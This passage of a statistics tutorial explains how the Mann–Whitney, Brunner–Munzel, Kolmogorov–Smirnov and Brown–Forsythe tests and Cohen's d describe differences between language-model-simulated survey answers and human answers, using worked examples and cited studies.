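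With more data, the Mann–Whitney test can reject more often even when the medians are equal. Karch drew one group evenly from the interval 0 to 1. Half of the other group came from 0 to 0.5 and half from 0.5 to 1.5, so both populations had a median of 0.5. As the groups grew towards 1,000 each, the rejection rate climbed to 100 percent. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, made the means equal too. The two populations were skewed and differed only in their standard deviations, one of which was 10 percent larger. With 1,000 people in each group, the test rejected in 99 percent of runs for one family of distributions and 28 percent for another. The probabilities of superiority were 0.56 and 0.52, so one group did tend to score higher, but it would have been wrong to report a difference in medians.

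The medians can also differ when the test detects no difference. In the earlier example, where 80 simulated people choose 1 and 120 choose 4, the simulated median is 4 and the human median is 3, but the probability of superiority is 0.50.

The Mann–Whitney test can be read as a comparison of medians when the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted by a fixed amount. The means and every percentile, including the median, then differ by that amount, so a rejection is evidence that they all differ. Some programs report a difference in medians with a confidence interval beside the Mann–Whitney p-value, but *Analyzing lognormal data* warns that this is valid only when the shapes are identical.

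A pure shift is impossible on a rating scale whose ends people use. Moving the reference human sample up by one point would put twenty people at 6 and leave nobody at 1. A weaker condition can hold, and does in sample B, where the share of people at or below each score from 1 to 4 is lower than in the human sample. B therefore has the higher mean under any numbering of the five answers that keeps their order. Sample C does not meet this condition, because 10 percent of humans choose 5 and nobody in C does. If the answers are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the human mean becomes 7.5 and C's becomes 3.5. The probability of superiority stays at 0.65 in C's favour, since it depends only on order.

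Karch gives an example in which the result of a test of means depends on how ordered categories are numbered. In the control group, 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent of patients fall into four ordered levels of improvement, and in the treatment group 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent do. With 10,000 patients in each group and levels coded 1 to 4, Welch's t-test, which compares two means, gives p > 0.999. Coding the lowest level 0 instead of 1 lowers p to 0.005. The Mann–Whitney test gives p > 0.999 under both codings.

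Means and medians always put several groups into a consistent order, but the probability of superiority may not. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives the example of the groups (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second group beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each in five of nine pairs. A study that ranks several models by pairwise Mann–Whitney tests could in principle find the same kind of cycle.

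For simulated scores, it is safest to say literally that one group's scores tend to be higher. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez cite Hart for this reason and interpret their results as differences in the relative distributions of ratings, although the median ratings of accepted and rejected papers were two points apart for all three models.

### Two null hypotheses

A p-value from the Mann–Whitney test can refer to two different null hypotheses:

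- the two distributions are identical;
- the probability of superiority is one half.

Identical distributions have a probability of superiority of one half, but so can different distributions, as sample A shows. The variance formula above comes from shuffling labels, so it is correct under the first hypothesis, whatever the shape of the distributions. It is correct under the second only if, when neither group tends to score higher, the groups don't differ in any other way. Karch argues that psychologists can rarely assume this, because groups with equal means often have unequal variances. The assumption is even less plausible for simulated scores, whose best-known fault is that their spread is too narrow.

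To calculate the error, suppose that the human population answers like the reference human sample and the simulated population like sample A. The probability of superiority is then exactly one half, so a valid test of the second hypothesis at the 5 percent level should reject in 5 percent of studies. The Mann–Whitney test would reject in about 7 percent with 200 people in each group, about 23 percent with 200 humans and 2,000 simulated people, and about 0.1 percent with 2,000 humans and 200 simulated people.

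This happens because most of the uncertainty now comes from the human scores. A human who chose 5 scores higher than everyone in A, and one who chose 1 scores lower than everyone. With only 200 humans, the estimated probability of superiority therefore varies with how many happened to choose 1 or 5. The Mann–Whitney formula assumes that both groups have the same spread and treats the 2,000 narrowly spread scores as typical, so it gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.016 when the actual value is 0.026.

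Karch's simulations show a similar error with bell-shaped data. The two populations had the same mean, but one had twice the standard deviation of the other, and one group was twice as large. The Mann–Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis in about 9 percent of runs, and larger samples did not lower that rate. Karch writes that the larger group had the wider spread, but the large-sample formula gives about 3 percent for that arrangement and about 9 percent for the reverse, so the reported rate almost certainly comes from runs in which the smaller group had the wider spread. In survey simulation, too, the human sample is usually smaller and more varied than the simulated one.

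The problem also occurs on short rating scales. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* found that, on a scale with three values, the test's error rates were close to the nominal level when the distributions were identical. When the distributions differed, the rates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, particularly with unequal group sizes. On scales with four to six values, the errors grew with the number of values.

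Under the first hypothesis, a researcher can validly make the weaker claim that the distributions differ, but the Mann–Whitney test is a poor way to establish it. With equal-sized groups drawn from the human and sample A populations, the test rejects about 7 percent of the time, however many people the study includes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is almost certain to detect that difference once the groups are large enough.

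### The Brunner–Munzel repair

The Brunner–Munzel test uses the probability of superiority, as the Mann–Whitney test does, but it estimates how much each group contributes to the uncertainty instead of assuming that both groups vary alike. Welch's t-test does much the same for means.

For each human score, find the share of simulated scores below it, counting ties as half. This is the *placement* of the human score in the simulated sample. Do the same for each simulated score in the human sample. Let V_h be the variance of the n human placements, V_s the variance of the m simulated placements, and P the estimated probability of superiority. Then

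W = (P − ½) / s, where s = √(V_h/n + V_s/m)

For large samples W is approximately standard normal if the true probability is one half. Brunner and Munzel recommended comparing it with a t-distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, with degrees of freedom

(V_h/n + V_s/m)² / [(V_h/n)²/(n − 1) + (V_s/m)²/(m − 1)]

Oku shows that s results from changing one person's score at a time, recording the effect on P, and treating the effects as if they added up.

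In sample B the two groups have nearly the same spread, so little changes. V_h is 0.077, V_s is 0.073, s is 0.0274 and W is 2.19, which again gives p ≈ 0.03. The test also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of superiority, from 0.51 to 0.61. A Mann–Whitney p-value alone does not show how close the lower end is to 0.5.

Using the Brunner–Munzel test instead matters when the simulated group is large and its scores vary little. Suppose that 2,000 simulated people, who give 100 answers of 2, 1,500 of 3 and 400 of 4, are compared with the 200 humans. The probability of superiority is 0.545. The Mann–Whitney test gives z = 2.67 and p ≈ 0.008, which most researchers would report as clear evidence that the model scores higher. The Brunner–Munzel test gives W = 1.76 and p ≈ 0.08, with an interval for the probability of superiority from 0.495 to 0.595. The results differ only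 because the two tests estimate the variance differently.

### Whether to use Brunner–Munzel by default

Karch recommends that psychologists use the Brunner–Munzel test as their default nonparametric test. He bases this on simulations designed to resemble psychological data. The Brunner–Munzel test's false positive rate never exceeded 6 percent, and stayed between 4.90 and 5.16 percent once the first group had at least 50 people. The Mann–Whitney test's rate was outside 4 to 6 percent in about 16 percent of the conditions, and ranged from 3.2 to 10.2 percent even with the largest groups.

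Karch found that this robustness hardly reduces power. In conditions where both tests were valid, their power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The Brunner–Munzel test had up to 4 points more power for symmetric distributions, while the Mann–Whitney test had up to 10 points more for skewed data with groups of unequal size. Karch would still use the Mann–Whitney test when researchers are confident that their data are skewed and that the distributions are identical if neither group tends to score higher. Karch advises against checking this with a preliminary test on the same data, because that distorts the error rates of the main test.

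Most of the replies concern small samples and strict thresholds. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, found that how well different variance estimators control error depends mainly on which group has the larger spread and on the ratio of the group sizes. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, show that the Brunner–Munzel test rejects too often in small samples, more noticeably at a threshold of 0.005 than at 0.05. The test's confidence interval can also extend outside the range 0 to 1, as in a small artificial data set where the estimate was 0.8 and the interval was 0.55 to 1.05. Brunner, who helped create the test, co-wrote both papers.

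Schüürhuis and colleagues propose a replacement, the C² test. It uses an unbiased estimate of the variance and multiplies the squared statistic by 4P(1 − P), which is 1 when P is one half and shrinks as P moves away:

C² = 4P(1 − P) × (P − ½)² / (estimated variance of P)

They compare C² with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the matching confidence interval always stays between 0 and 1. In their simulations, which included five-point scales, the C² test controlled false positives better than the Brunner–Munzel test at thresholds from 0.05 down to 0.001. Its false positive rate slightly exceeded the target in small samples of very skewed five-point data, where most answers fall into a few categories. Oku advises against the C² test when either group has fewer than 15 people, and recommends the Brunner–Munzel test until the major statistical packages include the C²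 test. For sample B, the C² test also gives p ≈ 0.03.

Fagerland left the Brunner–Munzel test out of the 2012 simulations on the grounds that few packages offered it and that it performed much like the Mann–Whitney test. Several R packages now include it. The two tests do perform similarly on the skewed distributions in that study, where the probability of superiority differed from one half and both tests should reject. Their results differ when the probability is one half and the two groups have unequal spreads and unequal sizes.

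For simulated scores, the case for Brunner–Munzel is stronger than Karch's general one. Researchers know beforehand that the spreads probably differ, and they usually have far more simulated people than human ones. Human samples of several hundred also avoid most of the small-sample problems. The C² test is the better choice for a study that tests hundreds of questions and corrects for multiple testing, because Brunner–Munzel is still a concern at strict significance thresholds. Such a correction can produce a threshold of 0.0001, and Schüürhuis and colleagues did not simulate thresholds that strict.

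### Power compared with the t-test

Replacing scores with their order discards information about distances, which might be expected to cost a good deal of power. For shifts it costs little. Statisticians measure the cost by *asymptotic relative efficiency*, the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need to detect the same small shift with the same power in large samples. For a population with standard deviation σ and density f, the efficiency of the Mann–Whitney test relative to the t-test is

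12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²

For normal data, the Mann–Whitney test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 3/π, or about 0.955, as Mood calculated in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*. The t-test is the best choice for such data, and a researcher who uses the Mann–Whitney test instead needs about 105 people for every 100 the t-test needs. Hodges and Lehmann (1956) proved in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* that the efficiency never falls below 0.864 for any continuous distribution, so the Mann–Whitney test needs at most about 116 people for every 100. The efficiency can also be well above 1, and it is 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

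These results cover pure shifts of continuous distributions, so they are only a guide for five-point ratings. In sample B the two tests give similar p-values, 0.028 for Welch's t-test and 0.030 for the Mann–Whitney test. When distributions differ in more than a shift, comparing the tests' power makes less sense because they test different hypotheses. In Fagerland's simulations, the t-test's rejection rate stayed at about 5 percent while the Mann–Whitney test rejected in 99 percent of runs, and both results were correct for the hypotheses tested.

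### What the test cannot see

The Mann–Whitney test cannot reliably detect differences that leave the probability of superiority at one half. The table shows its results for the four simulated samples from the previous sections, each with 200 people.

| Sample | Probability of superiority | Rank-biserial correlation | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrower) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B (slightly higher) | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2.17 | 0.03 |
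| C (narrower and higher) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 5.58 | 0.00000002 |
| Two-humped | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Sample A and the two-humped sample both get p = 1, the highest possible p-value. Both are symmetrical around 3, like the human sample, so for every pair in which the simulated score is higher, there is a mirror-image pair in which it is lower. The Brunner–Munzel and C² tests also give p = 1 for both samples, because they correct the variance but test the same quantity.

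Sample C's 0.65 correctly reflects its higher scores but doesn't show that the simulated answers cover only two categories. The test also barely responds when the simulation lacks the extreme answers on one side. In the earlier example where ten humans choose 1 and the simulation moves all ten to 2, the probability of superiority is 0.51 and p is 0.79. The test can fail to detect a difference in means, and a polarised simulation can even tend to score higher than the humans while having a lower mean.

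## What does Cohen's d measure?

Cohen's d measures how far apart two means are, in units of standard deviation. The Mann–Whitney test can miss a difference in means entirely, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not show whether the mean is what differs. With n human scores whose standard deviation is s_h, and m simulated scores whose standard deviation is s_s,

d = (simulated mean − human mean) / s_pooled

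s_pooled = √[((n − 1)s_h² + (m − 1)s_s²) / (n + m − 2)]

The *pooled standard deviation*, s_pooled, averages the spread of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Researchers who doubt that simulated scores should affect the denominator divide the difference in means by the human standard deviation alone, which gives *Glass's delta*.

The mean of sample B is 0.24 higher than the human mean. The standard deviations are 1.071 for B and 1.098 for the humans (dividing by n − 1 = 199). The pooled standard deviation is 1.085, so d = 0.24/1.085 = 0.22. On average, simulated people in B rate the statement about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than humans do. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units of the scale, so a researcher can compare gaps on a five-point question and a hundred-point one.

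### The interval around d

Cohen's d has no p-value of its own. The related test is the t-test for two means, whose statistic combines d with the sample sizes:

t = d × √(nm/(n + m))

With 200 people in each group, t is 2.21 and p is 0.028. If the same d came from groups of 20, t would be 0.70 and p about 0.49.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine d. The usual approximation starts from a standard error, which meta-analyses such as *Fructose-containing sugars and metabolic risk* compute (in squared form) as

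standard error of d ≈ √[(n + m)/(nm) + d²/(2(n + m))]

The standard error of d for sample B is 0.100, so the 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of d, runs from 0.02 to 0.42. A more exact method finds the smallest and largest population values of d that would make the observed t unsurprising, and it gives the same interval. The data are therefore as consistent with almost no difference as with a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

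The standard error formula assumes that both populations are roughly normal and equally spread. Suppose 200 humans answer like the reference sample and 2,000 simulated people answer like sample A. The formula gives a standard error of 0.074, but the standard deviation of d across studies would be about 0.145, so the interval would be about half as wide as it should be. Researchers with the individual scores can use a *bootstrap* instead, which redraws people with replacement from each group many times and recomputes d each time.

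In small samples, d slightly overestimates the difference in the population. *Hedges' g* corrects this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(n + m − 2) − 1), which lowers d by 4 percent with ten people in each group and by 0.2 percent with 200.

### Small, medium and large

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist the measure is named after, proposed these labels to help researchers decide how many participants a study needs. *A Power Primer* (1992) explains that a medium effect was meant to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a medium effect is a difference of 7.5 points. Cohen set small noticeably below medium "but not so small as to be trivial", and set large the same distance above medium. A study that compares two means at the 5 percent level needs 393 people in each group for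 an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one.

Cohen admits that he set these values subjectively, though later surveys found that medium was close to the average effect in various fields. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the benchmarks arbitrary and, citing Cohen, accepts them only for findings too new to compare with others. It argues that a treatment that reliably reduces suicides would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1.

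The labels are an even poorer guide to whether a simulation is accurate enough, because they describe effects that psychologists hope to find, whereas a simulation's d is an error. If a company simulates one of two customer groups to find out whether they differ by 0.2 standard deviations, an error like sample B's would be as large as the difference the company is looking for. A better standard is the smallest difference that would change the researcher's conclusion.

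### From d to the probability of superiority

If both sets of scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ, d determines the probability of superiority. Draw one simulated score and one human score at random and subtract the second from the first. The difference is itself normal. Its mean is dσ and its standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances add. The chance that it is positive is therefore

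probability of superiority = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For sample B this is Φ(0.156) = 0.56, the same as the figure from counting all 40,000 pairs.

Papers do not always count pairs the same way. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed psychological data, gives both this formula and a direct count that leaves out ties. For sample B, the direct count would be 0.43/(0.43 + 0.31) = 0.58. The difference is small here but grows when many people choose the same answer.

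Φ(d/√2) gives the probability that a random simulated score exceeds a random human score if both sets of scores are normal and either their variances or their sample sizes are equal. When the sample sizes are equal, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances, so √2 times the pooled standard deviation is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. When both the sample sizes and the variances differ, the formula is wrong. For example, if 200 human scores have a standard deviation of 1, 2,000 simulated scores have one of 0.5, and the simulated mean is 0.5 higher, the formula gives 0.73, but the true probability for normal scores is 0.67.

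Ratings from 1 to 5 cannot be exactly normal, and some patterns of answers are far from it. In the polarised example from the earlier sections, 80 simulated people choose 1 and 120 choose 4. There, d is −0.15 and the formula gives 0.46, but counting the pairs gives exactly 0.50. Researchers who have the individual scores should count pairs and keep the formula for studies that publish only summary statistics.

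### What d leaves out

Cohen's d for sample A is zero because A and the humans both have a mean of 3, even though A's spread is less than half the human one. A reader could easily mistake the 95 percent interval for A's d, −0.20 to 0.20, for good evidence that the simulation works. The two-humped sample also has a d of zero.

The standard deviations enter the formula only as a divisor. If the means are equal, d is zero however much the groups differ in spread or shape. If the means differ, less spread in the simulated scores makes the pooled standard deviation smaller and d larger. The same d can therefore come from a large gap between the means of widely spread groups or a small gap between the means of narrow ones.

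### Are the steps between ratings equal?

Cohen's d depends on how the answers are numbered, because taking a mean assumes that the steps of a rating scale are equal. If the five answers are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, sample B's d falls only from 0.22 to 0.18, but sample A's goes from 0 to −0.30. Sample A gets a perfect d of 0 only when the numbering happens to balance the two ends of the scale.

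Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make a stronger objection. A *metric model* is one that treats ratings as measurements on a scale with equal steps, as a t-test does. They surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert", the usual name for agreement scales, and found that every article analysing ordinal data used a metric model. They then showed that doing so can produce three kinds of error:

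- a false alarm, where the mean ratings differ although the underlying attitudes have equal means;
- a miss, where the mean ratings are equal although the underlying means differ;
- an inversion, where the group with the higher underlying mean has the lower mean rating.

"Underlying" refers to the *ordered-probit model*, which Liddell and Kruschke recommend instead. It assumes that people's attitudes are normally distributed on a continuous scale, and that thresholds divide this scale into the available answers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit such models in R.

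Simulated scores are especially prone to these errors. Suppose that 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent of humans choose the answers 1 to 5, as they might for a popular product. If their attitudes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds between answers are at −1.64, −1.28, −0.84 and −0.25. If the simulated attitudes have the same mean but half the standard deviation, hardly any fall below the lower thresholds. The mean simulated rating is then 4.64, against 4.25 for humans, and d is 0.43, a false alarm close to Cohen's medium effect. If the simulated attitudes are also 0.2 lower on average, the simulated ratings are still higher, with a d of 0.18, which is an inversion.

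*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows all three errors on one graph, which plots the mean rating against the mean and spread of the underlying attitudes. When two groups share the same thresholds and the same spread, the group with the higher underlying mean always has the higher mean rating. The errors on the graph therefore require unequal spreads, and simulated and human samples usually do differ in spread. A rank test does not fix the problem, since the probability of superiority in the false alarm above is 0.57, because the top answer combines mild and strong enthusiasm.

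### The defence of treating ratings as numbers

*Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* defends using means and t-tests on such data because studies since the 1930s have found them robust when the usual assumptions fail. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, also finds that these methods tolerate non-normal ratings and lose only a modest amount of power compared with continuous data. These findings address error rates, but not Liddell and Kruschke's point that a mean rating can misrepresent an attitude even when the test on those ratings works perfectly.

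*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends treating ratings as numbers in a different way, by criticising ordinal models. These usually assume that underlying attitudes are normally distributed, which is also often false. They derive the distances between answers from how often people choose them, and the article considers these distances no more plausible than equal ones. It concludes that for items with three to six answers, treating ratings as numbers is as defensible as using an ordinal model. The argument is about factor analysis, a method for finding the common dimensions behind many questions, but the point about normality also applies to comparing two groups. So the false alarm in the example above is an error only if the attitudes really are normally distributed.

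Researchers still disagree about when to apply metric models to ordinal data. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. To compare two independent groups on ordinal measures, the papers used the t-test 30 times, the rank-sum version of the Mann–Whitney test 34 times and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test once. Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that researchers should not apply metric models to single questions. The dispute is over scales that add up or average several questions. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging does not remove the errors that metric models introduce.

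Cohen's d describes a simulation's error fairly if the researcher claims that the simulation reproduces the average rating in a survey, because the mean is then the right quantity to compare. It can mislead when the claim is that simulated people hold the same attitudes as real ones, and the risk grows as the spread of the simulated scores shrinks.

### Why d is popular, and a score built on it

Cohen's d needs only two means, two standard deviations and two sample sizes, which published studies usually report. *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China*, a meta-analysis, used published means and standard deviations, and converted t-values, F-statistics or correlations when those were missing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests need every score, or at least the number of people giving each answer. A researcher comparing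 a simulation with a twenty-year-old questionnaire study may therefore be able to use only Cohen's d.

Security and privacy research is one field where this has happened. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, had language models take part in simulated versions of published studies. Four of their thirty tests concern attitudes, such as how much people worry about companies collecting their data. For each one, they computed d between the simulated and published scores, averaged it across the parts of the questionnaire and turned it into a score:

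score = 100 × (1 − |d|/2), or 0 if |d| is above 2

A d of 0.25 gives a score of 87.5. Cohen's small, medium and large differences score 90, 75 and 60, so a score that looks decent can reflect a large error. The average attitude score was 65.9, or a d of roughly 0.7. GPT-4.1-Nano had the highest score, 78.6 (a d of about 0.43), when given only basic demographic details. The other models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano, three Gemini Flash models from versions 2.5 and 3.0, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick. Newer models may score differently.

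Sample A and the two-humped sample would both get 100 out of 100. Sample B, whose spread nearly matches that of the human scores, would get 89.

Li and colleagues saw answers that varied too little, which sometimes lowered their score. When they gave the simulated people descriptions written around the topic of each test, 754 of 759 chose the top answer to a question about shredding or burning personal documents. With more general descriptions of the person's attitude to privacy, 461 did. Average attitude scores were 54.5 with the first kind of description and 71.9 with the second. Crowding at the end of a scale can lower the score because it moves the mean, but crowding around the human mean, as in sample A, leaves the score unchanged.

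In the benchmark's robustness check, Li and colleagues varied the divisor of 2, and the equivalent settings for their other tests, by 25 percent in each direction and found that the ranking of models barely changed. This check cannot detect the problem, because sample A scores 100 whatever the divisor is. Reporting the SD ratio beside the score would reveal it, since the ratio is 0.41 for A and 0.98 for B. The ratio requires only the standard deviations that d already uses.

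## When do the three disagree, and what does each disagreement mean?

The three measures can disagree because they describe different properties of the scores, and collecting more scores does not remove this kind of disagreement. They can also disagree because one of them has less power, in which case collecting more scores usually resolves the disagreement. Samples A and B show these two situations.

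The table compares each simulated sample with the reference human sample. It includes two samples from earlier sections, the two-humped one and the one with no extreme answers (0, 60, 80, 60 and 0). The p-values come from Smirnov's formula for D, the Mann–Whitney test for the probability of superiority and the t-test for Cohen's d.

| Sample | D | p | Probability of superiority | p | Cohen's d | p |
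|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrower) | 0.20 | 0.0007 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B (slightly higher) | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| C (narrower and higher) | 0.30 | <0.0001 | 0.65 | <0.0001 | 0.59 | <0.0001 |
| Two-humped | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| No extremes | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In sample A, only D differs from its ideal value. So the simulation has the right average and neither group tends to score higher, but the answers are distributed differently. With 2,000 people in each group and the same proportions, D would still be 0.20 and the other two measures would still be at their ideal values. The two-humped sample gives the same pattern for a different reason, so a reader can't tell from the pattern alone whether the spread or the shape is wrong.

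Sample B shows the reverse: the Mann–Whitney test and the t-test reject, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not, even when its p-value is computed by permutation. All three measures reflect the same slight shift, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs more data to detect it. With 2,000 people in each group, the threshold for D would fall to 0.043 and that test would reject too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov result alone therefore means that these data do not establish a difference, not that the simulated scores match the human ones.

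All three measures detect a difference in sample C, where the simulated people are more positive on average but none of them strongly agrees. When the measures agree like this, they show that the simulated and human scores differ and which way the average moved, but the scores may also differ in other ways.

The sample with no extremes passes on all three measures. With more data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov D would eventually become significant, but the Mann–Whitney statistic and Cohen's d would stay at their ideal values.

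### When the mean and the Mann–Whitney test point in opposite directions

The measures can also disagree about which group is higher. Suppose a researcher compares sample A with a polarised human sample, in which 80 people chose 1 and 120 chose 4. The simulated mean is 3.0 and the human mean is 2.8, so d is 0.18, with the simulation higher. Yet the probability of superiority is 0.43, which means humans tend to score higher. The Mann–Whitney test gives p ≈ 0.01, and the Brunner–Munzel test, which allows for the unequal spreads, gives p ≈ 0.04.

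Both statements are true because the mean takes account of how far apart two scores are and the probability of superiority does not. Of every 100 random pairs, the human scores higher in 54, the simulated person scores higher in 40, and six are ties. When the human wins, it is usually a 4 against a 3, and the average margin is 1.1 points. When the simulated person wins, it is usually a 3 against a 1, and the average margin is 2 points. The difference in means combines the two:

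0.40 × 2.0 − 0.54 × 1.11 = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The simulated people win less often but by more.

With 200 people in each group, the difference in means is not quite significant (p = 0.07). With 400 in each group and the same proportions, the simulated mean would be significantly higher by the t-test (p ≈ 0.01), but human scores would be significantly higher by the Mann–Whitney test, with an even smaller p-value. A paper could report either result as a significant finding.

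Numbering the answers differently can also reverse the difference in means. If the step from 3 to 4 counted double, so that a 4 became a 5, the human mean would be 3.4 and the simulated mean 3.1. The probability of superiority would still be 0.43.

The simulation's main failure is that too few of its respondents agree with the statement, and neither measure shows this. In sample A, 90 percent of respondents are at 3 or below, compared with 40 percent in the human sample, so D is 0.50. A pollster reporting the share who agree would get 10 percent from the simulation, when the human figure is 60 percent. The higher simulated mean would mislead that pollster.

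### Adding a test for spread

*The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2009) traces the idea behind the Brown–Forsythe test for spread to Howard Levene, who in 1960 proposed replacing each score with its distance from the group mean and comparing the average distances with an ordinary test of means. The Brown–Forsythe version measures distance from the median instead (*Statistical tests for homogeneity of variance for clinical trials and recommendations*). With two groups, its F-statistic is the square of the t-statistic for the distances.

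The human scores are 0.8 points from their median on average, and sample A's simulated scores are 0.2 points from theirs. This difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.060, so t is about 10 and F is 99.5.

| Sample | Average distance from median | Brown–Forsythe F | p | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | | | |
| A (narrower) | 0.20 | 99.5 | <0.0001 | 0.60 |
| B (slightly higher) | 0.80 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
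| C (narrower and higher) | 0.50 | 32.0 | <0.0001 | 0.70 |
| Two-humped | 1.00 | 10.5 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| No extremes | 0.60 | 10.0 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

The test resolves several of the ambiguous cases. It shows that A's large D comes from a difference in spread and that C differs in more than its average. It also detects the missing extremes, which the other three tests did not. It finds no difference in B, because B's scores are, on average, exactly as far from the median as the human scores.

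The two-humped sample has the same standard deviation as the human one, yet the Brown–Forsythe test rejects equal spread. The test compares average distances from the median, whereas the standard deviation squares distances from the mean, which gives the few far-off scores more weight. The two measures of spread can therefore differ, so a researcher who reports a Brown–Forsythe p-value should also report the SD ratio. The p-value alone doesn't show which group varies more, either.

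### Twenty-five questions about what is reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Brunner–Munzel and Brown–Forsythe tests side by side on real data. Courts often have to decide what is reasonable, such as how long a shop may take to clean up a spill, and some lawyers have suggested that language models could help. The study asked 500 people recruited online for numerical answers to 25 such questions, thirteen of them from an earlier survey. Half gave the amount they considered reasonable and half the ideal amount. The comparison with models used only the "reasonable" half.

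Patel and colleagues then put each question 20 times to 26 models, which makes 520 answers per question. The models date from 2024 and 2025:

- Claude models from 3.5 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5
- DeepSeek R1 and V3
- Gemini 2.0 and 2.5
- Llama 3.1 to 4
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Grok 3

Current models may answer differently. The prompts asked for a number without reasoning and gave the models no personas, so the simulated sample pools answers from chatbots that weren't imitating people.

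Before testing, the study removed outliers from both groups with a standard rule based on the interquartile range. That left 219 to 247 people and 392 to 518 model answers per question. Trimming the long tails of the human answers brings the two groups' spreads closer together, which makes a difference in spread harder to detect.

The study corrected each test for the 25 questions, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. The tests treat all the model answers as independent, an assumption questioned in a later section. After correction, the groups differed on 23 questions by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 19 by Brunner–Munzel and 20 by Brown–Forsythe. They differed on all three tests for 16 questions and on none for two.

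The other seven questions split into two patterns:

| Question | Brown–Forsythe F | D | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Days to accept a business contract | 67.0 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 3. Hours to reflect on a risky proposition | 30.2 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 6. Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood | 186.1 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 8. Percent of medical details a patient wants | 61.7 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
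| 9. Weeks to wait for a criminal trial | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 10. Hourly legal fees paid by a charity | 7.2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 24. Dating partners a parent introduces to a child in a year | 2.9 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

On questions 1, 3, 6 and 8, as in sample A, the distributions and spreads differ, but the Brunner–Munzel test finds no tendency for either group to answer higher. On question 6, for example, half of the model answers lie within two events of their median, while half of people's answers lie within five events of theirs. A study using only the Brunner–Munzel test would have counted all four questions as successes.

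On questions 9, 10 and 24, the models tend to give higher answers than people, but the test for spread is not significant. Question 9 is close to a pure shift. The median person would make a defendant wait six weeks for trial, and the median model answer is twelve. In both groups, half of the answers lie within four weeks of their group's median.

Equal spread is less certain for question 10, whose F of 7.2 gives p ≈ 0.007, which is not significant only because of the correction. Similarly, question 5, on construction delays, is one of the two questions on which no test found a difference, but its D of 0.14 gives p ≈ 0.005 by Smirnov's formula. Question 14, on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports them, is the stronger candidate for a match, with a D of 0.08, a probability of superiority of 0.52 and an F of 0.9.

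### Models that vary more than people

Simulated scores do not always vary too little. Patel and colleagues also compared the groups' *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the group's median, on 22 questions. The models had the smaller value on 13 questions, the groups tied on four, and the models had the larger value on five:

| Question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Hours to reflect on a risky proposition | 24 | 21 |
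| 10. Hourly legal fees paid by a charity (dollars) | 50 | 40 |
| 17. Days the government may detain an immigrant | 60 | 8 |
| 18. Weeks of GPS tracking without a warrant | 2 | 1 |
| 21. Error in a used car's mileage reading (miles) | 2,000 | 100 |

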